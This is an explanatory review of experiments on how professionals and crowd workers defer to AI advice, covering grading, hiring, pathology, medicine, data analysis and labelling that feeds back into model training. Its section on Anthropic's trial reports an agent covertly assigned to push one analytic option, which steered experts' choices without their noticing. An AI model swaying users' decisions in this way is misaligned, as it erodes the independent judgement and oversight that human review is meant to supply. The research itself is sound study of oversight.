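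Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI, since almost half the original error remained even when the harsh mark came from a colleague. If the teachers would otherwise have given the correct mark, the anchoring weight *w* from the earlier equation would be about 0.46 for a colleague's harsh mark and 0.53 for an AI's. The experiment can't confirm that assumption, because nobody graded the exercise without seeing a suggested mark. Some teachers may have disagreed with the checklist's scoring.

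The teachers left less error in place when the AI was harsh (1.58 points) than when it was lenient (1.81 points). But the AI label affected harsh and lenient marks differently. A student with an unfairly low mark lost a little more when the mark was attributed to an AI rather than a colleague of the teacher, while a student with an unfairly high mark kept most of the benefit either way.

Some press accounts omit or misstate this distinction. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports the harsh marks but not the lenient ones. The teachers did not generally trust AI more than humans, and they rated its ability lower than a colleague's. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, covers both but says that teachers returned the AI's lenient marks to their fair level. The revised marks were still too high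 or too low by an average of 1.8 points.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks in place because they thought the AI was competent. They attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility, which add up to more than 100% because they were calculated separately. This explanation doesn't fit the ratings well, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it was harsh, although the difference was smaller than when it was lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left the AI's mark alone may have rated its ability higher to justify her decision.

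The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. This is a reason to doubt that familiarity with AI protects against its errors, but some of the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to establish that these teachers are worse at reviewing AI.

The experiment didn't vary the students' gender or ethnicity, so it measured error rather than social bias. The effect it found would produce a disparity if an AI were unfairly harsh towards one group more often than another. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial to test for disparities directly. They planned to give 3,000 teachers identical work under different student names. The teachers would have no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh.

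### Stereotypes and biased recommendations

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, tests for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. The experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

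The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness prevented bias in this case, though a national scandal is a much stronger warning than a sentence on a screen. The civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

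Other studies support both of these points. Gaudeul and colleagues cite one in which police officers followed AI advice selectively, depending on whether it matched their professional intuition. They also cite an experiment with a gender-biased AI, in which only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes in society chose to rely on it less. Awareness of a specific stereotype may be more useful than general knowledge that AI can be biased, because reviewers then know what to look for.

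Ben Green and Yiling Chen raised the question of unequal responses to advice in 2019, in *Disparate Interactions* and *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and in the later study also to assess loans. Participants who saw a computer's risk score made worse predictions than the score alone and could not judge how accurate it was. In the first study, the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants weren't judges, and the experiments predate today's language models, so they are weak evidence about current practice. They still matter because they showed that testing a score for bias is not enough if people respond to it differently for different groups.

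A more recent experiment at the University of Washington found much greater deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and others asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The bias therefore came from the AI.

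The 90% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't mean that reviewers generally accept nine in ten biased recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that human review does not reliably reduce bias even when the AI is only moderately biased. This reading is reasonable, but reviewers choosing between equally good candidates have little reason to reject any recommendation. They might reject more recommendations if the AI favoured obviously less qualified candidates.

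An AI's bias can also change direction when an employer updates its software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of CVs, with 24,024 comparisons per model, and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. A human reviewer's own bias may therefore partly cancel the old model's bias but add to the new one's. For example, the HR professionals in the Commission's experiment initially favoured women slightly, which would partly offset the bias of a model that favoured men but reinforce the bias of one that favoured women.

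### Why some people defer and others resist

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compare an AI's advice with a colleague's, so they can find more deference to AI even though teachers corrected much of its error. The Commission's researchers compare participants with someone who always follows the AI, so they describe 55% agreement as algorithm aversion. They also compare participants with colleagues who had no AI, and there they find that the AI influenced decisions enough to change which groups benefited.

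| Experiment | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No AI, or always following the AI | Low reliance, but choices shifted towards the generic AI's bias |
| Goulas and colleagues | The same mark from a colleague | More deference to AI for harsh marks, no clear difference for lenient ones |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | The same advice from a human expert | No extra deference to the algorithm |
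| University of Washington | No AI | Strong shift towards the groups the AI favoured |

The same person could therefore count as averse in one study and deferential in another. Suppose a recruiter accepts 60% of an AI's recommendations. She would have made the same choice 50% of the time without seeing them, and would have accepted 55% of them from a colleague. If the AI is nearly always right, she is too sceptical of it, but she still moves towards its advice and trusts it more than a colleague's.

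The tasks also differ. The Washington participants had no strong reason to prefer one candidate over another, so the recommendation could settle the choice. The Commission's professionals saw a separate grade for each of six characteristics and had just written down which ones mattered to them, which may have encouraged them to use their own criteria. They could also discount the overall grade because they disagreed with a single component, such as the interview score.

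The Greek teachers had a checklist, which should have made it easier to reject a wrong mark. Their behaviour suggests that the direction of an error matters too. Goulas and colleagues propose that people take harshness as a sign of competence. Another possible explanation is that teachers attribute a colleague's strictness to a bad reason, such as tiredness or dislike, but assume a strict AI has applied the rules. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

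These results don't support a single figure for how much professionals rely on AI. The Commission's 55% and Washington's 90% describe different choices, and neither would be a sensible estimate for a bank or a recruitment agency without evidence from its own reviewers.

### What short paid tasks cannot show

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. The Commission's professionals were randomly assigned to use the generic AI or not, so the AI probably caused the shift towards men among those who used it. The size of that shift is much harder to generalise to other settings.

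One reason is that mistakes cost the participants almost nothing. An HR professional who followed every recommendation of the generic AI would have earned about 84 cents more on average, and a banker about 43 cents. The Greek teachers earned nothing for accuracy. Instead, the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. A real lender loses far more when a borrower defaults, and a real teacher may have to explain a mark to a student. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, but could also make them reluctant to override an AI because they would be blamed if they were wrong.

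The tasks also made little use of professional knowledge. HR managers chose people to add up numbers, partly on the basis of the applicants' incomes. They had no full CVs and couldn't ask applicants questions, and several later said that important information was missing. Their failure to beat random choice is therefore weak evidence of how well they hire in their own firms. The experiment also couldn't show how much reviewers gain from information the model lacks.

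The Commission's sample excludes 985 of the 2,852 professionals who entered the survey because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the task. Removing them makes the results easier to interpret, but in practice people who misunderstand such a system would still use it. They might follow it more, follow it less or make more random choices.

Another limitation is that the experiments were short. Each teacher reviewed one exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and the Commission's professionals made 12 choices without learning how any of them turned out. In a real job, people may learn where a system tends to fail, or they may stop checking after weeks without seeing a mistake. A short experiment can't show which happens, and it can measure carry-over only if the researchers take the AI away and test participants again.

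These experiments also did not retrain a model on the participants' decisions. They can show that advice changes people's decisions, but not whether a model retrained on those decisions would give different advice. Recruitment platforms in real use provide evidence on repeated decisions, but seldom with random assignment.

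## Experiments on clinicians and data analysts

The HR managers and bankers in the Commission's experiment could make little use of their expertise. Pathologists examining tissue and statisticians choosing a method do the work they trained for, so experiments on them better test whether expertise protects people from a model's errors and biases.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Pathologists routinely estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. They often disagree, partly because cell types differ greatly in size, so the area tumour cells cover is a poor guide to their number. The estimate matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA, and direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. If a sample has fewer than that and the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation.

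Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's prediction for each image. In both rounds they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI was a working detector trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

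The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI, which also reduced the harm done by time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's AI-assisted estimate moved to the wrong side too. This happened in 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, or roughly 39 out of 560.

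That figure is easy to misread because the 560 cases include those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, which could not produce this kind of reversal. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in, say, 140 cases, experts reversed a correct answer in 28% of them. But some reversals might have happened without AI, since a pathologist who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't separate these reversals from those the AI caused. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the AI round always came second.

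For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues started from a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (AI's prediction − own first estimate)

An expert who says 20% alone and 30% after seeing the AI's 40% gives the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5, the same quantity as *w* in the earlier equation for suggested labels. The study then used a regression to predict each expert's second estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction influenced the second estimate nearly as much as the first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Time pressure also made the estimates that resulted from reversals less accurate, but it didn't make reversals more frequent.

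The regression may exaggerate the AI's influence. An expert who looks at an image again and gets closer to the truth will usually also get closer to a reasonably accurate AI's prediction, even if she never sees it. Time pressure makes this worse because her first estimate becomes a less reliable guide to her second. Running the same regression on two unaided rounds would show how much of the apparent anchoring comes from seeing the AI's prediction.

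A weight of 0.5 is also not necessarily a mistake. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than relying on one of them, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats averaging as generally rational. The reversals are better evidence of harm, because in those cases the experts had been right and the AI was wrong.

### Experience and reliance

The pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence in a reviewed result is therefore a poor sign that the reviewer checked it, since the confidence may come from agreeing with the AI.

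Relying less on an AI isn't the same as making fewer mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and could change their answers after seeing an AI's diagnosis. These were their responses when the AI disagreed with them:

| | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 |
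| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 |

Professors rejected the AI's advice more often than residents did, and their rejections led to a correct diagnosis more often than those of junior residents. Even so, most of those rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, whereas clinicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis were right 96% of the time. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had also given the correct diagnosis, so bad advice can't explain those changes.

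The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found a similar pattern. Experienced clinicians as a group tended to trust AI less, but individuals often couldn't tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. This general caution makes decisions worse when the AI is good, although it helps when the AI is poor.

Experts may do better when they have the time and means to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. The study is small, and people who know more data science may differ in other ways, but it suggests that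 an employer who wants the benefit of expertise has to accept slower work.

### Physicians who saw contrary outcomes

The pathologists and ear specialists did not learn what happened to their patients, though this might have helped them judge when to distrust the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians this feedback in two experiments (105 in the first and 118 in the second). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

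The patients' labels did not affect their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

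| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 68 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating of the drug was about right for the "less sensitive" patients but too high for the "highly sensitive" ones. A rating near 70 for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments suggests that many of them based their rating only on the share of treated patients who recovered, which was about 70%. To see what the drug contributed, they also needed to look at untreated patients, but in the first experiment a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

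Following the labels also created a disparity in recovery. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A hospital that compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the AI's labels were correct, and a model retrained on those rates would learn the same false distinction. A hospital could detect this outcome feedback loop by comparing only treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

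In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this particular AI made a significant difference to whom they treated. The effect may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public who saw labels without any mention of AI, and no comparison group of physicians saw labels from another source.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels might have been reasonable, because the disease was unfamiliar, doctors learn to follow established classifications, and nobody told the physicians whether this one had passed any tests. But they argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen. This argument is strongest for the second experiment, where the physicians on average gave a useless drug a substantial rating even for patients whom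 the AI had labelled less sensitive. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, in which doctors know the disease and can consult a patient's history.

### Anthropic's trial with data analysts

These medical tasks all had a correct answer, but much expert work consists of choices with more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these choices themselves when an AI agent does the rest. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes. The participants spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

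The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to make four choices along the way:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
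| Method | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |

The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026) that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

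On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched its randomly assigned option 50% of the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Many probably had no prior opinion, since the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

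The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Its indirect effect seems to have been larger. The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating with more people.

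Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent a position.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. Analysts normally justify a method by its merits, not by who suggested it, so some may have known where the idea came from. The figure does show that a manager who read their explanations would learn little about that influence.

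The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how well analysts resisted the AI's influence. With only 50 participants, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, but nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and all were new to the subject they were analysing. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on how to measure a farm's productivity. The trial therefore provides more evidence about technical skill than about deep knowledge of a field.

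Herdagdelen and colleagues also note that they told the agent to take sides and used a single task with synthetic data. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration protects less against choosing a convenient analysis. The main effect is so large that such a choice is unlikely to explain it.

IT之家 also reports benefits from the agent. Serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. But the comparison group had only 11 analysts, so 55% is six people. All 11 had chosen to work without AI, and they may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation.

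### Choices with several defensible answers

A reviewer who checks one of these reports for mistakes may find none, because every calculation can be correct and each option is defensible. The bias appears only across many reports. Suppose an analysis that takes the less favourable option on all four choices gives an estimate of 1.5%, and each more favourable option adds one percentage point. An analyst then needs at least three favourable options to exceed the board's range of 3% to 4%. If analysts chose at random, 31% of reports would exceed it. If an agent always argued for the favourable option and analysts followed it 86% of the time on each choice, 90% would.

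The usual measures of automation bias don't help here because they count how often people accept wrong advice. Randomly assigning the agent's preference solves the problem by making that preference unrelated to the merits of the options. Outside an experiment, the preference isn't randomly assigned, and an auditor who sees an analyst and an agent agree can't tell which of them made the decision.

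Real agents also have default preferences. When Herdagdelen and colleagues gave the agent no assigned position, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. In the trial, the agent's positions were assigned by coin flip, so it pushed analysts in different directions and its influence largely averaged out across the group. If ten teams used the same agent with its default preferences, it would push them all the same way, and a reader might mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

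Still, it is hard to fault any single analyst. The agent gave honest reasons for a reasonable option, and it is usually good to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. An analyst with no strong view also loses little by accepting a defensible suggestion, particularly from an agent that writes sound code. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

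The coin flip is the best reply to this defence. If analysts had weighed both options and chosen the stronger, most would have ended up with the same one whichever side the agent took. Instead, the agent could lead them to either one by, in the paper's words, "making the case for only one option". In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Their choices may have been reasonable given what they heard, but they are poor evidence of what the analysts would have chosen after hearing the case for both options.

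How much this matters depends on what the employer wants from the expert. If the job is to produce one competent analysis, following the agent may be fine. But if the expert's signature is supposed to show that the expert also thought the question through, it no longer does. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes a demanding standard. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who had merely repeated the agent's case could probably explain why the choices fit, but not how the alternatives might change the conclusions.

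### Carry-over

An analyst who has adopted an agent's arguments may use them again when working alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested for this kind of carry-over in three experiments that simulated a medical diagnosis. Some participants first classified images with the help of a biased AI, while others worked without it. The AI's recommendations led the first group into errors, and these participants repeated the AI's errors when they later did the task unaided.

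The task required no medical expertise. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) explains that participants had clear classification criteria, could classify accurately without help, and could have noticed the AI's mistakes. That makes the result more surprising, but it doesn't show that experienced doctors would respond the same way. Participants may have treated the AI as a teacher and concluded that the criteria had an exception, whereas a doctor who has seen years of cases would have more reason to think the AI was wrong.

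*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an algorithm and back. The studies involved more than 1,200 participants, according to The Debrief's *Researchers Reveal Startling Psychology Behind How AI Biases Affect Humans*. In one, a first group judged whether computer-generated faces looked happy or sad, and showed a slight bias towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers showed a stronger bias. A second group then judged the faces, saw the algorithm's answers and could revise their own. Many changed their answers to sad, and over time they also became more likely to say sad before seeing the algorithm's answer.

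According to Sharot, the algorithm's bias is stronger because exaggerating a tendency can improve its predictions. If people call an ambiguous face sad 55% of the time and the algorithm has to give one answer, it will match their labels most often by always choosing "sad". In the earlier equation for suggested labels, the model reproduces the average of its labels, so the equation omits this exaggeration and may understate how much bias a feedback loop can create.

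The experiment on financial managers used biased pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants who had seen them picked a white man more often than before when asked which of several people was a financial manager. Participants in these studies mostly said they were unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. They were less easily swayed when they believed the advice came from a person. Similarly, the Greek teachers kept more of the error in a harsh mark when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

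Carry-over passes on a model's mistakes, but it could also help to train a junior doctor, since accurate advice improved people's judgements in these studies.

There is little evidence of carry-over in clinicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and others in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and begun to apply them. A case study can't rule out other reasons for the change, such as new colleagues or a different mix of patients. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a model for several months, then remove it and compare the two groups' decisions on the same cases.

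## Experiments on labelling and feedback to models

A model's mistakes can carry over into people's own judgements, and they can also enter the data for later models through suggested labels. When an annotator confirms or edits a suggestion, the software stores the result as "ground truth", which developers then use to train and grade later models. A stored label looks the same whether the annotator thought about it for a minute or clicked "correct" at once.

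Most participants in the experiments on labelling and feedback were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online and usually have no training in the subject. Crowd workers label a lot of real training data, so the results apply fairly directly to that work. The results are weaker evidence about doctors or lawyers who label data in their own field.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowd workers in the United States checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

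The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others. Half the workers were offered a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong.

Workers judged about two thirds of these figures correctly. That is a weak result, since rejecting all seven would have scored 57%. How often they caught an error depended on its type:

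| Error in the AI's figure | How often workers caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

In another table the AI's figure was correct, but workers had to know two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity to confirm it, and only 21% got it right. A model trained on such labels would learn most of the conceptual mistakes but few of the typos. The paper notes that this could favour companies whose reports are unclear or misleading. A specialist in emissions accounting would probably catch more of the conceptual mistakes, but the experiment didn't test specialists.

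Workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. The paper's abstract stresses that they accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), and the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly changed their criterion, not their sensitivity. A developer may still want to avoid this shift, because nobody rechecks the wrong figures that workers accept. The paper suggests having one group flag errors and another correct them.

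A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism may go with other traits, such as carefulness, so this doesn't prove that making people sceptical would improve their work. The paper warns that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they check its output themselves.

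The bonus and the accuracy of the first three figures made no meaningful difference. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the workers' mistakes the suggestions caused.

### When reviewed labels become the answer key

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included an unaided group. They asked 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" for people whose job influenced their decision. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

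Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Without suggestions, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40%. With suggestions, it was between 81% and 87% across the three formats, so telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. The unaided group labelled only four excerpts as mentioning a decision to get vaccinated based on data. Labellers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text labelled 19 that way, which tied for second among personal motives. A health department that relied on their labels might have planned its campaign around a motive that unaided readers rarely saw.

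Majority voting offers little protection against this and can make it worse. If each worker has a 30% chance of choosing a doubtful label unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 16% to 84%. Voting cancels out mistakes that workers make independently, but a suggestion pushes all five toward the same label. Suggestions also make workers agree more often, which researchers commonly treat as a sign of reliable labels. Among labels that all five workers chose, the overlap with GPT-4 rose from 8% without suggestions to between 28% and 38% with them.

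Schroeder and her co-authors then used the labels to grade the models. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the answer key's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The researchers also repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, a model with publicly available weights.

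| Who wrote the answer key | GPT-4's score | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided workers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows. Changing only the answer key removed about 60% of GPT-4's apparent shortfall from a perfect score. The earlier equation for anchored labels predicts this kind of inflation.

Some of the increase could reflect better labels. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so their majority label is a doubtful standard, and a suggestion may have reminded them of a label they had overlooked. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers. Both models may have detected things the workers missed, or they may have applied the labels in a similar way that differed from the workers'. Labels from experts who hadn't seen the suggestions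 could help settle this. Either way, 0.79 is not a fair test score, because each model was scored against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer per excerpt, partly because they also had to rate them, but they generally felt more confident in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be harder to sway. The trained analysts in Anthropic's trial adopted most of their agent's choices, which is a reason to doubt that technical training is enough to prevent this influence.

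### Correcting a model's reasons

A label shows whether a model's answer is right, but not whether the model reached it for a good reason. For example, a model may diagnose X-rays correctly because of something in the background that happens to go with the disease, and then fail at another hospital. Explanatory interactive learning lets people correct such reasons. The system shows its answer and highlights the part of the image behind it, the radiologist marks that part as irrelevant, and the algorithm updates the model. This makes better use of her expertise than a yes or no, but it also gives her mistakes a more direct effect, because the model may lose a real clue if she wrongly rules out part of the image.

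Some earlier research suggested that the quality of such corrections might depend on the order in which people happen to see a system's successes and failures. In a 2021 study by Nourani and others, people who saw a system succeed at first relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail at first underestimated it. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, looked for this effect in a task closer to real explanatory learning. They showed 713 crowd workers blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a model, which was in fact fictitious, had found a face. The workers had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

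In the first experiment, every worker saw 40 photographs, and the model's box was correct in 60% of them. For one group the model improved halfway through, from 40% to 80% correct. For another it got worse by the same amount, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The final boxes covered about 76% of the true face area in all three groups, and the groups trusted the model equally.

The clearest order effect appeared when the face was hard to find and the box was wrong. Workers who had seen many early errors ended with boxes that overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The model's wrong boxes generally had a small influence on workers. Perfect corrections would have left an average overlap of 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. The actual average was 18%.

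Workers in the second experiment completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from their feedback before the second. In the first session, the model's accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. In the second, all the groups saw the same photographs, and they agreed with the model about equally often and corrected it about equally well. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

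Together with the lack of any effect from the first three tables in *Bias in the Loop*, this is good evidence that early errors don't generally spoil people's later feedback. The participants weren't experts, but almost everyone is good at recognising faces, so they had the skill the task required. The experiments can't show what happens when an early error is more memorable than a misplaced box. For example, a radiologist who has seen a system miss a cancer may distrust it for much longer.

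Giving feedback can affect people's opinion of a model even if the order of its errors doesn't. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 crowd workers saw 90 images from a simulated face detector. Some workers corrected the detector's boxes and believed it was learning from their corrections. The others only said whether each result was right. Everyone saw 18 errors, ordered so that the detector's accuracy over three rounds rose for some workers, fell for others and stayed the same for the rest.

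The workers who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it was less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect was modest, and explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember. They didn't measure whether these workers would later override the detector more often, and they cite other research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. An employer that asks its experts to improve a model should therefore be careful about treating their opinion of it as neutral.

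### Artists whose preferences kept changing

The best evidence about professionals who guide a model over a long period comes from 3D design. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues built a system that simplifies 3D models by removing some of the polygons that make up their surfaces. Simpler models display faster but can look worse, and the right balance is partly a matter of judgement. The artist rated each of four simplified versions from 1 to 5, or 0 if faulty. The system converted these ratings into preferences between pairs, chose new settings that the artist should like better, and offered four more versions.

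Two professional artists used the system for three months and started 549 rating sequences. They ended 415 after the first round without asking for any improvement. Only 16 of the remaining 134, or 12%, led to a satisfactory result. In a follow-up laboratory study, 20 people, 16 of whom had no experience of 3D modelling, reached a satisfactory result in 97 of 200 sequences.

This doesn't show that experts are worse at guiding such a system, because the professionals were working on more complex models for real projects, and the novices in the laboratory seem to have been easier to satisfy. But the novices' ratings didn't usually improve either. Of the 79 laboratory sequences that lasted at least four rounds, only four showed a clear upward trend.

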